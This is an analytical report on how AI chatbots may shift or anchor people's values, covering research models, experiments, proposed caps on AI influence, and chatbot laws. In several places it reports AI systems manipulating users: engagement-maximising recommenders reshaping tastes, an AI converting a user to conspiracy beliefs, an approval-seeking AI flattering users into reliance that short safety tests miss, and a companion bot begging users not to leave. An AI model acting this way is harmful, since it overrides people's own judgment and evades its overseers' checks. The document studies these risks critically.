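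Chatbots may also pull everyone towards the political centre. Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how popular chatbots shape political conversations, and found that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. The news site Hvylya reports that Grok nudged people towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) also describes most larger models as leaning slightly left on average. UnHerd (2026) called Burn-Murdoch's analysis "at best, questionable". The analysis was a simulation, so it can show which way chatbots push people but not how far people move.

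People with moderate views would hardly notice a pull towards the centre, but people with unusual views on many subjects would feel pressure on all those views at once. The piecemeal condition could therefore fail for dissenters even if it held for most people, and the majority often discovers its mistakes through dissenters' objections.

A company that tried to shift many values might have trouble hiding it. Velez and colleagues point out that steering users broadly to the left or right would change a chatbot's answers on many topics, so outside auditors would have more chances to detect the bias than if the company steered users on a single issue.

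### A loop that hardens beliefs

The anchoring hypothesis starts from the feedback loop in which people shape AI and AI shapes people. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop can lock in a whole population's beliefs, including false ones.

In the model, many users and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user gets new evidence and tells the AI what they believe and how confident they are. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Users treat this report as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the AI. They therefore count their own evidence twice, become overconfident, and pass the extra confidence back to the AI in the next round.

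Each trip around the loop multiplies this recycled confidence by:

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

A trust of 1 means giving the other's stated confidence full weight, and a trust of 0.1 means giving it a tenth of that weight. If the product is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and everyone gradually learns the truth from new evidence. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh everything people learn later, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never reaches the right answer. With 100 users, a trust of 0.1 in each direction gives a product of 1 (100 × 0.1 × 0.1), and a trust of 0.2 in each direction gives 4.

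A system with a billion users could easily cross the threshold if the AI trusted each user as much as it would in a small group. But if it instead averages its users' beliefs, each of 100 users gets a hundredth of the weight. The product then equals the users' trust in the AI, and the group locks in only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Some people may trust it that much about medicine or tax, but probably fewer would about whether to forgive a brother.

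Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, played by the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. Each held an opinion on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary. On all four questions, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. On whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, the group began split into two camps, with an overall average of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds. This is weak evidence about humans, because copies of one model, told how far to trust an authority, are likely to agree. The result also conflicts with Burn-Murdoch's finding that chatbots pull people away from extremes.

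Many of the artificial people changed their minds a great deal before the group settled. Lock-in of this kind would begin with many changes at once, so a society in the early stages might look as if it were changing too fast.

### Less variety in real chats

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and picked out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They then arranged the concepts in a tree, with general ones near the root and specific ones at the tips. A set of messages counts as diverse if two concepts picked from it at random usually sit on distant branches.

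If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time, and it should fall faster when OpenAI switches users to a version trained on newer human data. The results were mixed:

| Test, for value-related concepts | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 | Diversity fell |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 | Diversity rose |
| Trend at three switches to a new version | Turned downwards each time |
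| The same heavy users before and after switches | Fell, but narrowly missed statistical significance |

Other measures of diversity mostly gave the same results for two of the switches, but not for the third. For heavy users, all six measures declined, but only two of the declines were reliable.

What people type to a chatbot is also only a rough guide to their values. If a new version is better at some tasks, people may use it more for those and ask it a narrower range of questions without changing their values. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity dropped, and would like AI companies to run randomised experiments. Even if the drops reflect changes in values, they fit the simultaneous-change hypothesis at least as well as they fit anchoring, because many people's values would have shifted together soon after a release.

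### An assistant that remembers who you were

Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* how AI could anchor each person's values separately. In their scenario, everyone has a personal assistant that keeps a profile of their values and gives advice to match. The profile is a running average of the user's past values, so it always lags slightly behind their current ones. Following the advice pulls the user back towards those earlier values.

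The model treats a person's values as a point in space. Another point marks the values that would serve them best in their present circumstances, and it moves as the world changes. Four numbers determine what happens in each step of time:

- α is the strength of the assistant's pull. The user moves this fraction of the way towards the profile.
- λ is the assistant's learning rate. The profile moves this fraction of the way towards the user's current values.
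- w is the rate at which the user learns from experience. The user moves this fraction of the way towards the values that suit their circumstances.
- v is the distance that circumstances move.

If circumstances keep moving steadily in one direction, the user and the profile end up following at the same speed, each some distance behind. To move by v in each step, the profile must trail the user by v/λ. The assistant therefore pulls the user backwards by α × v/λ. To keep moving by v in spite of this, the user has to learn enough from experience to make up for both:

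w × lag = v + αv/λ

lag = (α + λ)v/(λw)

The lag is how far the user's values are behind their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues' default settings are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, which give a lag of 0.08. Without the assistant's pull, it would be 0.04. Dividing by v turns these distances into time:

| | α | λ | Lag | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull from the assistant | 0 | any | 0.04 | 20 |
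| Default settings | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 |
| Assistant learns quickly | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 24 |
| Assistant learns slowly | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 120 |

An assistant that learns about its user more slowly holds them back more, because it pulls them towards an older version of themselves. Making AI update less often to protect people's values could therefore make this problem worse. But λ describes only how quickly an assistant updates its profile of one user. A company could release new models rarely and still let each assistant keep that profile up to date.

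The assistant in this example delays change, but in the long run people's values still move by 0.002 a step. That pace falls if circumstances depend partly on what people value, as laws and institutions do. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". Suppose institutions move towards the average person's values at the same rate as people learn from their circumstances. With no pull from AI, society then changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. It changes at a third of that speed with the default settings, and at a seventh if the assistants learn slowly.

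People also take longer to adjust to a sudden shift in circumstances. By the model's equations, they close half of the gap in about 14 steps without the pull, 25 with the default settings, and about 80 with a pull five times as strong. Tomašev and colleagues describe this slow recovery as value lock-in, but they also prove that people in their basic model always recover eventually.

People may not notice the delay. In the model, how much they use the assistant depends on how closely its profile matches their current values, and the match can be close even when both are out of date. With the slow-learning assistant in the table, users are 120 steps behind their circumstances but would still rely on it about 95% of the time. Flattery would make the delay even harder to notice. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed people's opinions almost 50%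 more than other humans did, and users trusted them more.

The lag also grows if people learn about the world through the assistant. If half of what the user takes to be their circumstances is really the assistant's out-of-date profile, the lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18 with the default settings. In practice, an assistant might do this by choosing news to suit who the user used to be. The user would then be losing the independent background theories that Daniels wanted.

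### What the lag depends on

The formula depends on some large assumptions, most importantly that a best set of values exists for each set of circumstances, so that being behind is always bad. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that change can be harmful, for instance when a society is losing respect for human rights, and that attachment to older values might then protect people. If circumstances had begun to reward cruelty, a user 120 steps behind would be morally better off than one who had kept up.

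In the basic model, the assistant also has no values except those it has learned from its user, which is not true of today's chatbots. Everyone in the model has an assistant, all assistants and users share the same settings, and nobody is born or dies, although new generations account for much of the change in real societies. The numbers are illustrative, since no study has measured α or λ for a real product, and a time step could be a day or a month.

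In *Tailored to you*, the closest experiment on assistants that remember their users, 992 participants asked for advice every day for five days. They used either an ordinary model, one that remembered earlier conversations, or one that had their answers to a questionnaire. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information. But a profile can hardly go out of date in five days, so the experiment couldn't show whether an old profile holds people's values in place.

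In an appendix, Tomašev and colleagues relax the assumption about agendas by adding a fixed set of values, chosen by the developer, that pulls on every assistant's profile. The result supports the simultaneous-change hypothesis. Suppose two communities have no contact with each other and their best values lie at +1 and −1, while the developer's lie at 0. If the developer's values pull on the profile as strongly as the user's do, the default settings bring the communities to +0.5 and −0.5, halving the difference between them. The appendix keeps the developer's values fixed, but if a new release moved them, the same equations would eventually move every user's values half as far.

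### Telling the hypotheses apart

Evidence that people are becoming more alike would not settle the question, because simultaneous change and Qiu's form of lock-in both predict it. More useful observations would follow the same people over time:

| Observation | Simultaneous change predicts | A personal anchor predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Values that heavy users change in a year | More than similar people who use AI little | Fewer |
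| Direction of the change | The same for most users of one model | Towards each user's own earlier values |
| The weeks after a new version | Several values shift together | Little happens |
| Turning off the assistant's memory | Little difference | Users change more |
| After a divorce or a move abroad | New values resemble other users' | Old values persist longer than in people without an assistant |

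Comparing heavy and light users of AI is the weakest of these tests, since the two groups probably differ in other ways. AI companies could run a better test by randomly choosing who gets a new version first, or whose assistant has a memory, and asking everyone to rank their values before and after. They would need to repeat the questions for a year or more to see whether changes last, and ask about groups of related values to see whether several change at once.

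AI might hold in place the values people often argue about with it, while the ones they seldom discuss drift together. An assistant can anchor people only to values they have revealed to it. Someone who often argues with it about politics or religion gives it a detailed profile of their views, and it may learn to agree with them. But if they have never mentioned privacy or what adult children owe their parents, its advice on those subjects has to come from its training, which it shares with every other copy.

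AI could also shift a person's values first and then hold them in place. A student who starts using an assistant at eighteen might pick up several of its values within a year. The profile would record them like any others, because a running average includes values whether or not someone has thought them through. By the time the student is thirty, the assistant might be pulling them back towards values they originally got from it.

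Stable values would help people judge changing ones only where the two are connected. A woman could use her unchanged religious beliefs to question a new idea about what she owes her parents, but her equally firm views on tax would not help her.

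## How could a limit on AI's influence over values be defined?

Simultaneous change and anchoring both leave people with different values than they would have had without AI, since anchoring prevents changes that would otherwise have happened. A limit on AI's influence could therefore restrict the size of this difference. Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose such a limit, called bounded influence, in *Constructive Alignment*. They accept that regular use of any system will change what people want, sometimes for the better, so they try to limit influence instead of ruling it out.

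### A cap and a budget

The proposal compares two policies, a policy being a rule for what an AI does in each situation. One is the policy a company wants to use. The other is a baseline, such as an AI that intervenes as little as possible. The gap between them at time t is:

gap(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

- θ_t is the person's preferences at time t, which could be a list of numbers.
- π is the AI's policy, and π₀ is the baseline policy.
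- E is the average over everything that might happen under a policy, since neither people nor AI systems are fully predictable.
- d is a measure of the distance between the two averages.

The AI's policy then has to meet two conditions:

gap(t) ≤ δ_max at every time t

gap(0) + gap(1) + … + gap(T) ≤ B

The first limit is a cap on the gap at any moment. The second is a budget for the sum of the gaps up to a final time T.

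The two conditions can forbid different changes. Suppose a woman rates the importance of loyalty at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and would have kept doing so without an AI assistant. If the assistant raises her rating to 0.6 for a whole year, the weekly gaps add up to 5.2. If it raises her rating to 0.9 for two weeks and the effect then disappears, they add up to only 0.8. A budget of 1 for the year would forbid the first change and allow the second, while a cap of 0.2 on the gap in any week would do the opposite. The total also depends on timing, since a lasting change of 0.1 adds 5.2 if it begins in the first week of the year and 0.1 if it begins in the last.

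Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large the cap and the budget should be, or which distance and baseline to use. They also use "preferences" broadly, to cover passing wants, practical goals, personal identity and abstract values. A limit meant to protect values would have to exclude passing wants, or a new taste in music could use up the budget.

### A gap is not a speed

Kanwal and Tran present the cap as a limit on the speed of change, and describe δ_max as the largest "single-step shift" allowed. But the formula compares a person's values with the baseline at the same moment, so it doesn't directly limit how much they change from one day to the next. If the baseline stays at 0.5 and the cap is 0.2, an assistant could raise a value to 0.7 on Monday and lower it to 0.3 on Tuesday. The value would fall by 0.4 in a day without ever being more than 0.2 from the baseline.

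A true speed limit would compare one step with the next:

d(E_π[θ_{t+1}], E_π[θ_t]) ≤ s

Here s is the largest change allowed in one step. The two kinds of limit can give opposite results, as these invented cases show. In the first two cases, the value would have stayed at 0.5 without AI.

| What happens to the value | Cap of 0.2 on the gap | Speed limit of 0.02 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.01 a week for a year | Forbidden from week 21 | Allowed |
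| Jumps by 0.15 in a day and stays there | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Stays at 0.5 when it would have risen to 0.8 | Forbidden | Allowed |

The speed limit is closer to Neurath's rule, because it allows any amount of change as long as the change is gradual. But it can't prevent anchoring. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the values of people with an assistant eventually change as fast as everyone else's, but lag further behind their circumstances. Preventing both dangers would take both kinds of limit.

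The speed limit also needs no baseline, which makes it easier to apply but less fair. It would hold the AI responsible even for a change in values that followed a divorce or a war. To avoid this, a regulator could subtract the change that would have happened in the same week without the AI, but the limit would then need a baseline.

### Which distance?

Kanwal and Tran list several options for d. The simplest is to add up the sizes of all the changes. Another is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

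Suppose a person has ten values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Policy A moves one value by 0.5, and policy B moves each of the ten by 0.05.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Number of values that moved at all | 1 | 10 |
| Number that moved by 0.1 or more | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the square roots of the changes | 0.71 | 2.24 |

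A Euclidean cap of 0.2 forbids A and allows B. The piecemeal condition requires the reverse, because A leaves nine unchanged values to test the tenth against and B leaves none. The problem is that the Euclidean measure squares each change, so one a tenth of the size counts for only a hundredth as much. An AI can therefore have more total influence by spreading it over more values.

Applying policy B once would probably do little harm, since a value that has moved by 0.05 is almost the same value. The danger is greater if a speed limit uses the Euclidean distance. With a limit of 0.2 a month, an AI could repeat policy B every month, and after ten months each of the ten values would have moved by 0.5.

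Counting the values that have changed is closer to what the piecemeal condition requires, but someone has to decide how large a change must be to count. If the threshold is 0.1, a company could move every value by 0.09 and report no changes. Adding up the square roots of the changes needs no threshold and still penalises spreading change across many values, but it exaggerates tiny errors. If a survey misjudged each of the ten values by 0.01, the total would be 1.0 even if no value had changed, which is more than the score for policy A.

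The limit could also give more weight to central values. In the earlier example, a religious faith has a link of weight five to each of nine other commitments. Its links add up to 45, while each of the other commitments has links totaling 13. Weighting by links would therefore make a shift in the faith count about three and a half times as much as the same shift in another commitment. But this would protect a central prejudice as much as a central virtue. It would also require a map of each person's values, which nobody has. People could instead tell an assistant which of their values they most want it to leave alone.

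Values that come in groups need a limit for each group. If a rule allows at most three values in ten to change, all three could belong to the same group of five, which would be enough to make the other two change as well.

None of these measures separates open changes from settled ones. A woman who thought hard about a new idea of loyalty and accepted it two years ago is still some distance from her baseline, so the change still counts against the cap. The piecemeal condition would stop counting it once she had checked it against her other values. A limit that followed the condition exactly would count only the values that have changed since she last checked them, and cap that number in each group. It is hard to know when she has checked them. She could report it herself, but an assistant might persuade her that she had thought about something enough.

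### Would it help to require coherence?

Bounded influence is one of five constraints in Kanwal and Tran's proposal. Another, inner coherence, keeps the total conflict over time between a person's different kinds of preference below a set tolerance. On its own, this constraint could reward the change that weakens the test of coherence, even though it seems like a natural way to protect that test.

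The ten-commitment example shows why. If an AI replaces the commitments one at a time with matching new ones, and we count the broken links after each replacement, the counts add up to 165. If it replaces all ten at once, the total is zero. Kanwal and Tran measure conflict between kinds of preference rather than between single values, but an AI that changed someone's wants, goals, identity and values together would pass their test in the same way.

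Kanwal and Tran also require that people endorse what has happened to them, judged by their final preferences. L. A. Paul's vampires would pass that test too. The constraints are meant to work together, so bounded influence has to be the main safeguard against a sudden wholesale change. Whether it prevents one depends on the choice of distance measure.

### Safe shifts in recommender systems

Researchers have tried a similar limit on recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see. A recommender designed to keep people watching for months can do better by changing their tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed penalising a recommender for causing preference changes that depart from "safe shifts", which are changes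 its designers have some reason to trust.

Carroll and colleagues used two rough versions of a safe shift. In one, the person's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if the recommender picked items at random. The researchers then asked how much the person would have enjoyed the same recommendations if their preferences had followed the safe course, rather than measuring the distance between sets of preferences directly. If someone now loves what the system shows them but would otherwise have found it worthless, the system has probably changed them a lot.

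They tested the idea on 1,000 simulated users. The scores below show how well each system's recommendations suited three sets of preferences: the users' current ones, their original ones, and the ones they would have had with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current | Original | With random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
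| Aims for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system pleased its users most, but only after changing them so much that their original selves would have got nothing from its choices. The penalty prevented most of this change and reduced engagement by about 30%.

The higher total is weaker evidence for the limit than it looks, because Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised system to maximise that total. It shows that a system can learn to respect such a limit, but not that the limit is a good one. They also designed the simulation so that the system would benefit from manipulating users, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. The simulated users' "preferences" were momentary tastes for content, which are much easier to simulate than values.

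### Why strict limits recommend doing nothing

Some of the same researchers later examined what an AI should aim for when it can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). Their paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, defines influence more strictly than Kanwal and Tran do. Under its definition, an AI influences someone if it makes their preferences any more or less likely to develop in a particular way than an AI that does nothing would.

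Using the whole probability distribution catches influence that averages miss. Suppose an assistant has an even chance of raising someone's concern for animals from 0.5 to 0.9 or lowering it to 0.1. The average is still 0.5, so Kanwal and Tran's gap is zero, even though the assistant is certain to change the person's concern greatly. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence, but it would also count the slightest change.

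Their main example concerns Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. At first Bob rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes them, he rates being shown more at 100. An AI that tries to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings, each made by his values at the time, will convert him if it has three rounds or more. Over three rounds, converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone scores 30.

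Judging everything by a person's original preferences doesn't reliably prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, which would change his preferences so that he wished it hadn't.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible aims for an AI and found that each either allowed influence that seems wrong or was too cautious to be useful. Two were especially strict. One allows the AI only actions that leave the natural course of a person's preferences unchanged. In all five worked examples, that meant doing nothing, if showing ordinary news counts as doing nothing for a recommender. The other, ParetoUD, lets the AI act only if both the person's present self and every self the AI could bring about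 would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. That meant doing nothing in four of the five examples.

Under ParetoUD, an objection from any version of a person is enough to block an action. Bob's current self objects to being converted, so the AI must not convert him, which seems right. But some version of the person also objects to most changes worth making. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her off the couch, though once she has exercised she is glad it did. ParetoUD forbids the nudge. It allows influence only where every version of the person agrees, as with Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

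Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for its caution, and their cap avoids this by tolerating some influence without requiring every possible self to agree. But Bob's case and Diana's are mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues gave them the same ratings and the same possible changes, so no formula that uses only those numbers can forbid the conversion and allow the nudge. A cap can't do so either, because both people move the same distance.

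Diana can check whether exercise was good for her by how she sleeps and what her doctor says, but Bob's new beliefs may leave him trusting only the sources that gave him those beliefs. The numbers don't reflect this difference, so a limit on distance would work better alongside a test of whether people still have independent ways to judge the change.

### Measuring values

Any of these limits requires someone to measure values, and the measurement can be wrong or can change the values. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people liked a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the odds were the same. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they prefer partly creates the preference. For example, a yearly questionnaire about loyalty might prompt more thought about loyalty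 than any chatbot did.

Ordinary variation in people's answers could also exceed the limit. Suppose a person's ten values don't change at all, but a survey's measurement of the change in each is typically off by 0.1. The measured Euclidean distance would be about 0.32, well over a cap of 0.2. Averaging over many people before calculating the distance removes most of this error, but it also cancels out real changes in opposite directions, as with the assistant that might either raise or lower someone's concern for animals.

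Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing people's choices when researchers can't observe their preferences directly. Researchers could, for example, ask people who use an assistant and people who don't to divide the same sum between their family and a charity. This comparison is inexpensive and concrete, but one choice can reflect several values, and people can change how they justify a choice long before they choose differently.

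An AI company could instead estimate its influence with a model of its users, as the 2022 study did. Carroll and colleagues used records of users' past choices to train a model of how users change, then trained a second set of recommenders on that model. The model ranked the systems correctly, but it gave the manipulative one a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. This made the system that a limit would most need to catch look about twice as good as it was. An accurate model of people's values would raise a different concern, because the company could also use it to manipulate them.

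Measuring influence once, before a product's release, would not be enough. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) proves this for a related quantity, reliance, which is the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice. In the paper's model, some messages build reliance, for instance by flattering the user. A test at launch would find no reliance and approve the system, but 69 of these messages would raise a user's reliance from zero to half if each closed 1% of the remaining distance to complete reliance and none of the effect faded.

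In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy for an AI that seeks approval is to give plain, helpful answers if its memory of the user is wiped every 15 rounds. If the memory lasts 16 rounds, the best strategy includes making the user rely on it. A safety test made of short conversations could therefore miss the problem.

A cap enforced throughout limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but it doesn't undo the effects of earlier advice. Oberman leaves changes in values for later work, but the point seems to apply to them too. If an assistant persuades a man to leave his church, a later cap on its influence won't bring back the friends he lost, and their absence will keep shaping what he cares about. Oberman also notes that a cap restricts helpful influence as well as harmful influence.

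### Compared with what?

Every limit except the plain speed limit needs a baseline, and each of the obvious choices has a serious flaw:

| Baseline | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's values when they began using AI | Counts growing up, or having a child, as AI influence |
| Random recommendations | Hardly anyone lives that way, and a chatbot has no clear equivalent |
| The same person without AI | Nobody can observe it, and other people's use of AI affects it |
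| The previous version of the same AI | Small permitted shifts add up over many releases |
| A good human adviser | Someone has to decide which advisers are good |

The last option, comparing an AI's influence with that of a human in the same role, is more promising than it may seem. Kanwal and Tran suggest it for education, where the sensible comparison is with a human tutor. A tutor who had no effect on what pupils cared about would be a poor one. People have long experience of judging how much influence is acceptable from a teacher, a doctor or a priest, and the standards differ by role.

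It is hard even to say what doing nothing would mean for a chatbot. If someone asks whether to forgive their brother and the chatbot declines to answer, they may take the refusal as a sign that the question is shameful or dangerous. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is often hard to define, and say this is a reason for more caution in such cases.

Using life without AI as the baseline also assumes that such a life is harmless. Kanwal and Tran point out that this is the wrong standard where people are already heading towards addiction, discrimination or violence. A cap on how far AI can move people from that course would restrict an AI that helped a man stop drinking as tightly as one that encouraged him to drink.

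The most practical approach is probably an experiment that gives an AI assistant to some people and not to others. But as AI spreads, the people without it will still read articles that AI helped to write and talk to friends who use it. Suppose AI raises the average score for a value by 0.10 among its users and by 0.06 among everyone else. The measured difference would be only 0.04, so a regulator with a cap of 0.05 would approve a system that had shifted both groups by more than the cap. Comparing towns or countries would reduce the error, since fewer people in the comparison group would know a user, but it would be hard to find places that were otherwise alike.

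### One person and everyone

A limit that works for one person can fail for a society. Suppose support for some value is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a population, and everyone above 0.5 would vote for a law based on it. The vote would be tied. If an AI moves each person by 0.05 in a random direction, the vote stays almost tied. If the AI moves everyone upward by 0.05, the law wins with 55%. A cap of 0.05 per person allows both shifts, and no individual would notice much difference between them. The shared shift also leaves fewer unaffected people who could notice a mistake.

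A separate limit on the population's average would catch this, and it could be much tighter than the individual one because researchers can measure averages far more precisely. If people's ratings typically differ by 0.25, comparing two groups of 10,000 would usually reveal an average shift of 0.01. No survey could reliably detect a shift that small in one person. The limit would also have to cover the spread of values, because if chatbots pull everyone towards the centre, as Burn-Murdoch's simulations suggest, dissenters could disappear without the average moving.

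Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework becomes harder to apply once people influence one another, because effects on a group aren't the sum of effects on individuals. Oberman's guarantee likewise covers only one person's relationship with one AI. Oberman adds that the people who run any institution enforcing a cap also use AI. If a shared assistant gradually changed their idea of how much influence is acceptable, they might raise the cap and sincerely believe they had good reasons.

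## What limits on the pace of AI influence exist or have been proposed?

No rule in force limits how far or how fast AI may change people's values, or requires anyone to measure such changes. Kanwal and Tran's cap and budget are only proposals. Governments have mostly regulated how long people talk to chatbots and which tricks chatbots may use on them. Companies decide for themselves how often their chatbots' behaviour changes.

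### Reminders and breaks

Most rules on time spent with AI concern companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or confidant. New York's law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), requires operators to tell all users that they are not communicating with a human. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), also requires operators to suggest taking a break, but only to users they know are minors. China's rules on "human-like" AI, whose final text the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), cover adults too.

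| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets regular notices | All users | Known minors | All users |
| How often | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours | Every three hours | Every two hours of continuous use |
| Message | This is not a human | Take a break; this is not a human | Watch the time |
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |

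Chinese providers must also remind users who seem to be growing dependent that the replies come from AI. An English summary, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), also ties the two-hour reminder to signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation that reminder applies to all users.

None of these laws was written to slow changes in values. Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, wanted to interrupt emotional attachment to AI. He told reporters that people start to treat an AI as human even though they know it isn't, and that a reminder interrupts this process (BTPM, *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors*, 2025).

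The laws also largely fail to cover a single AI adviser that people consult about everything. China's rules exclude question-answering services, work assistants and educational tools unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators of general-purpose chatbots may not know whether the law covers them. It also says that before passing the bill, California's lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits. Operators there will have to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but not changes in what users believe or value.

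Time prompts may not even reduce use by much. TikTok tested one that appeared by default after 60 minutes, and average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, a drop of 1.4%. According to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024), a project manager at the company described the feature's real goal as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". TikTok is a video feed rather than a chatbot, but such a small drop gives little reason to expect much from a notice that comes after three hours.

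Session length may also be the wrong thing to limit. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 considered themselves dependent on AI. The dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, but session length didn't reliably distinguish the two groups. Someone who asks a chatbot twenty five-minute questions a day spends 100 minutes with it and never sees a three-hour reminder. The survey measured self-reported dependence, not changes in values, but people would also pick up advice on many subjects at once by asking frequent short questions.

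Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, thinks reminding people that they are talking to a chatbot might do harm. She and a colleague argue in an opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, that reminders could worsen the distress of isolated people and are unlikely to protect those who knowingly chose to talk to a machine. Alex Ambrose, at an American technology think tank, advises lawmakers against regulating time limits at all. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) prefers controls that parents can set. Ambrose also counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026.

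### Telling people what the chatbot is for

A reminder could make people more careful even if they use AI just as much, but just telling them that they are dealing with AI doesn't seem to have this effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a message about a public policy. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the effect did not differ significantly between messages attributed to an AI, messages attributed to a human expert and messages with no label.

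Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested live conversations a week before a European Union rule took effect that requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy:

| What participants were told | Average shift, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| That the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
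| That, plus the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions | 6.3 |

The label failed, probably because it gave people no new information: at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Those who had seen the instructions reported arguing back more. That is encouraging for coherentists, because arguing back is one way to compare a claim with one's existing beliefs. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions straight after the conversation, on issues they had picked because people's opinions on them were easy to change. They also warn that the effect may wear off as people get used to such notices.

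Disclosure of this kind also works only if there is an aim to disclose. In Frantzi and colleagues' study, the version of GPT-4o that moved people towards feminism had no instruction to do so. A company can publish every instruction it gives a model without revealing a leaning the model picked up in training.

### Persuasion and manipulation

The strictest laws on influence concern manipulation, not ordinary persuasion. Persuasion in this sense offers people reasons they can examine and reject, while manipulation gets around their judgment, for instance by deceiving them or playing on guilt. Philosophers disagree about where the line falls, but many cases are clear. In an experiment from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. In one version it answered, "I exist solely for you, remember?" and begged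 them not to leave. A companion that instead reminded someone of a question they had wanted to ask would also be trying to keep them there, but they could judge whether the question was worth staying for.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 covers techniques that work below a person's awareness, as well as purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

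The words "otherwise would not have" set a baseline of the kind Kanwal and Tran need, but only for individual decisions. A chatbot that slowly changed what someone thinks they owe their parents might never cause an identifiable harmful decision. A chatbot that relied on honest arguments could also change a person's views on loyalty, religion and work in the same month without breaking the ban, no matter how many of those changes were unsettled at once.

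A ban on manipulation protects the test of coherence in another way. Someone frightened into a decision by a chatbot hasn't had the chance to compare that decision with their other commitments, and someone the chatbot has lied to will compare it with false beliefs. So the ban may help people test each change better, even if it doesn't reduce the number of changes they face.

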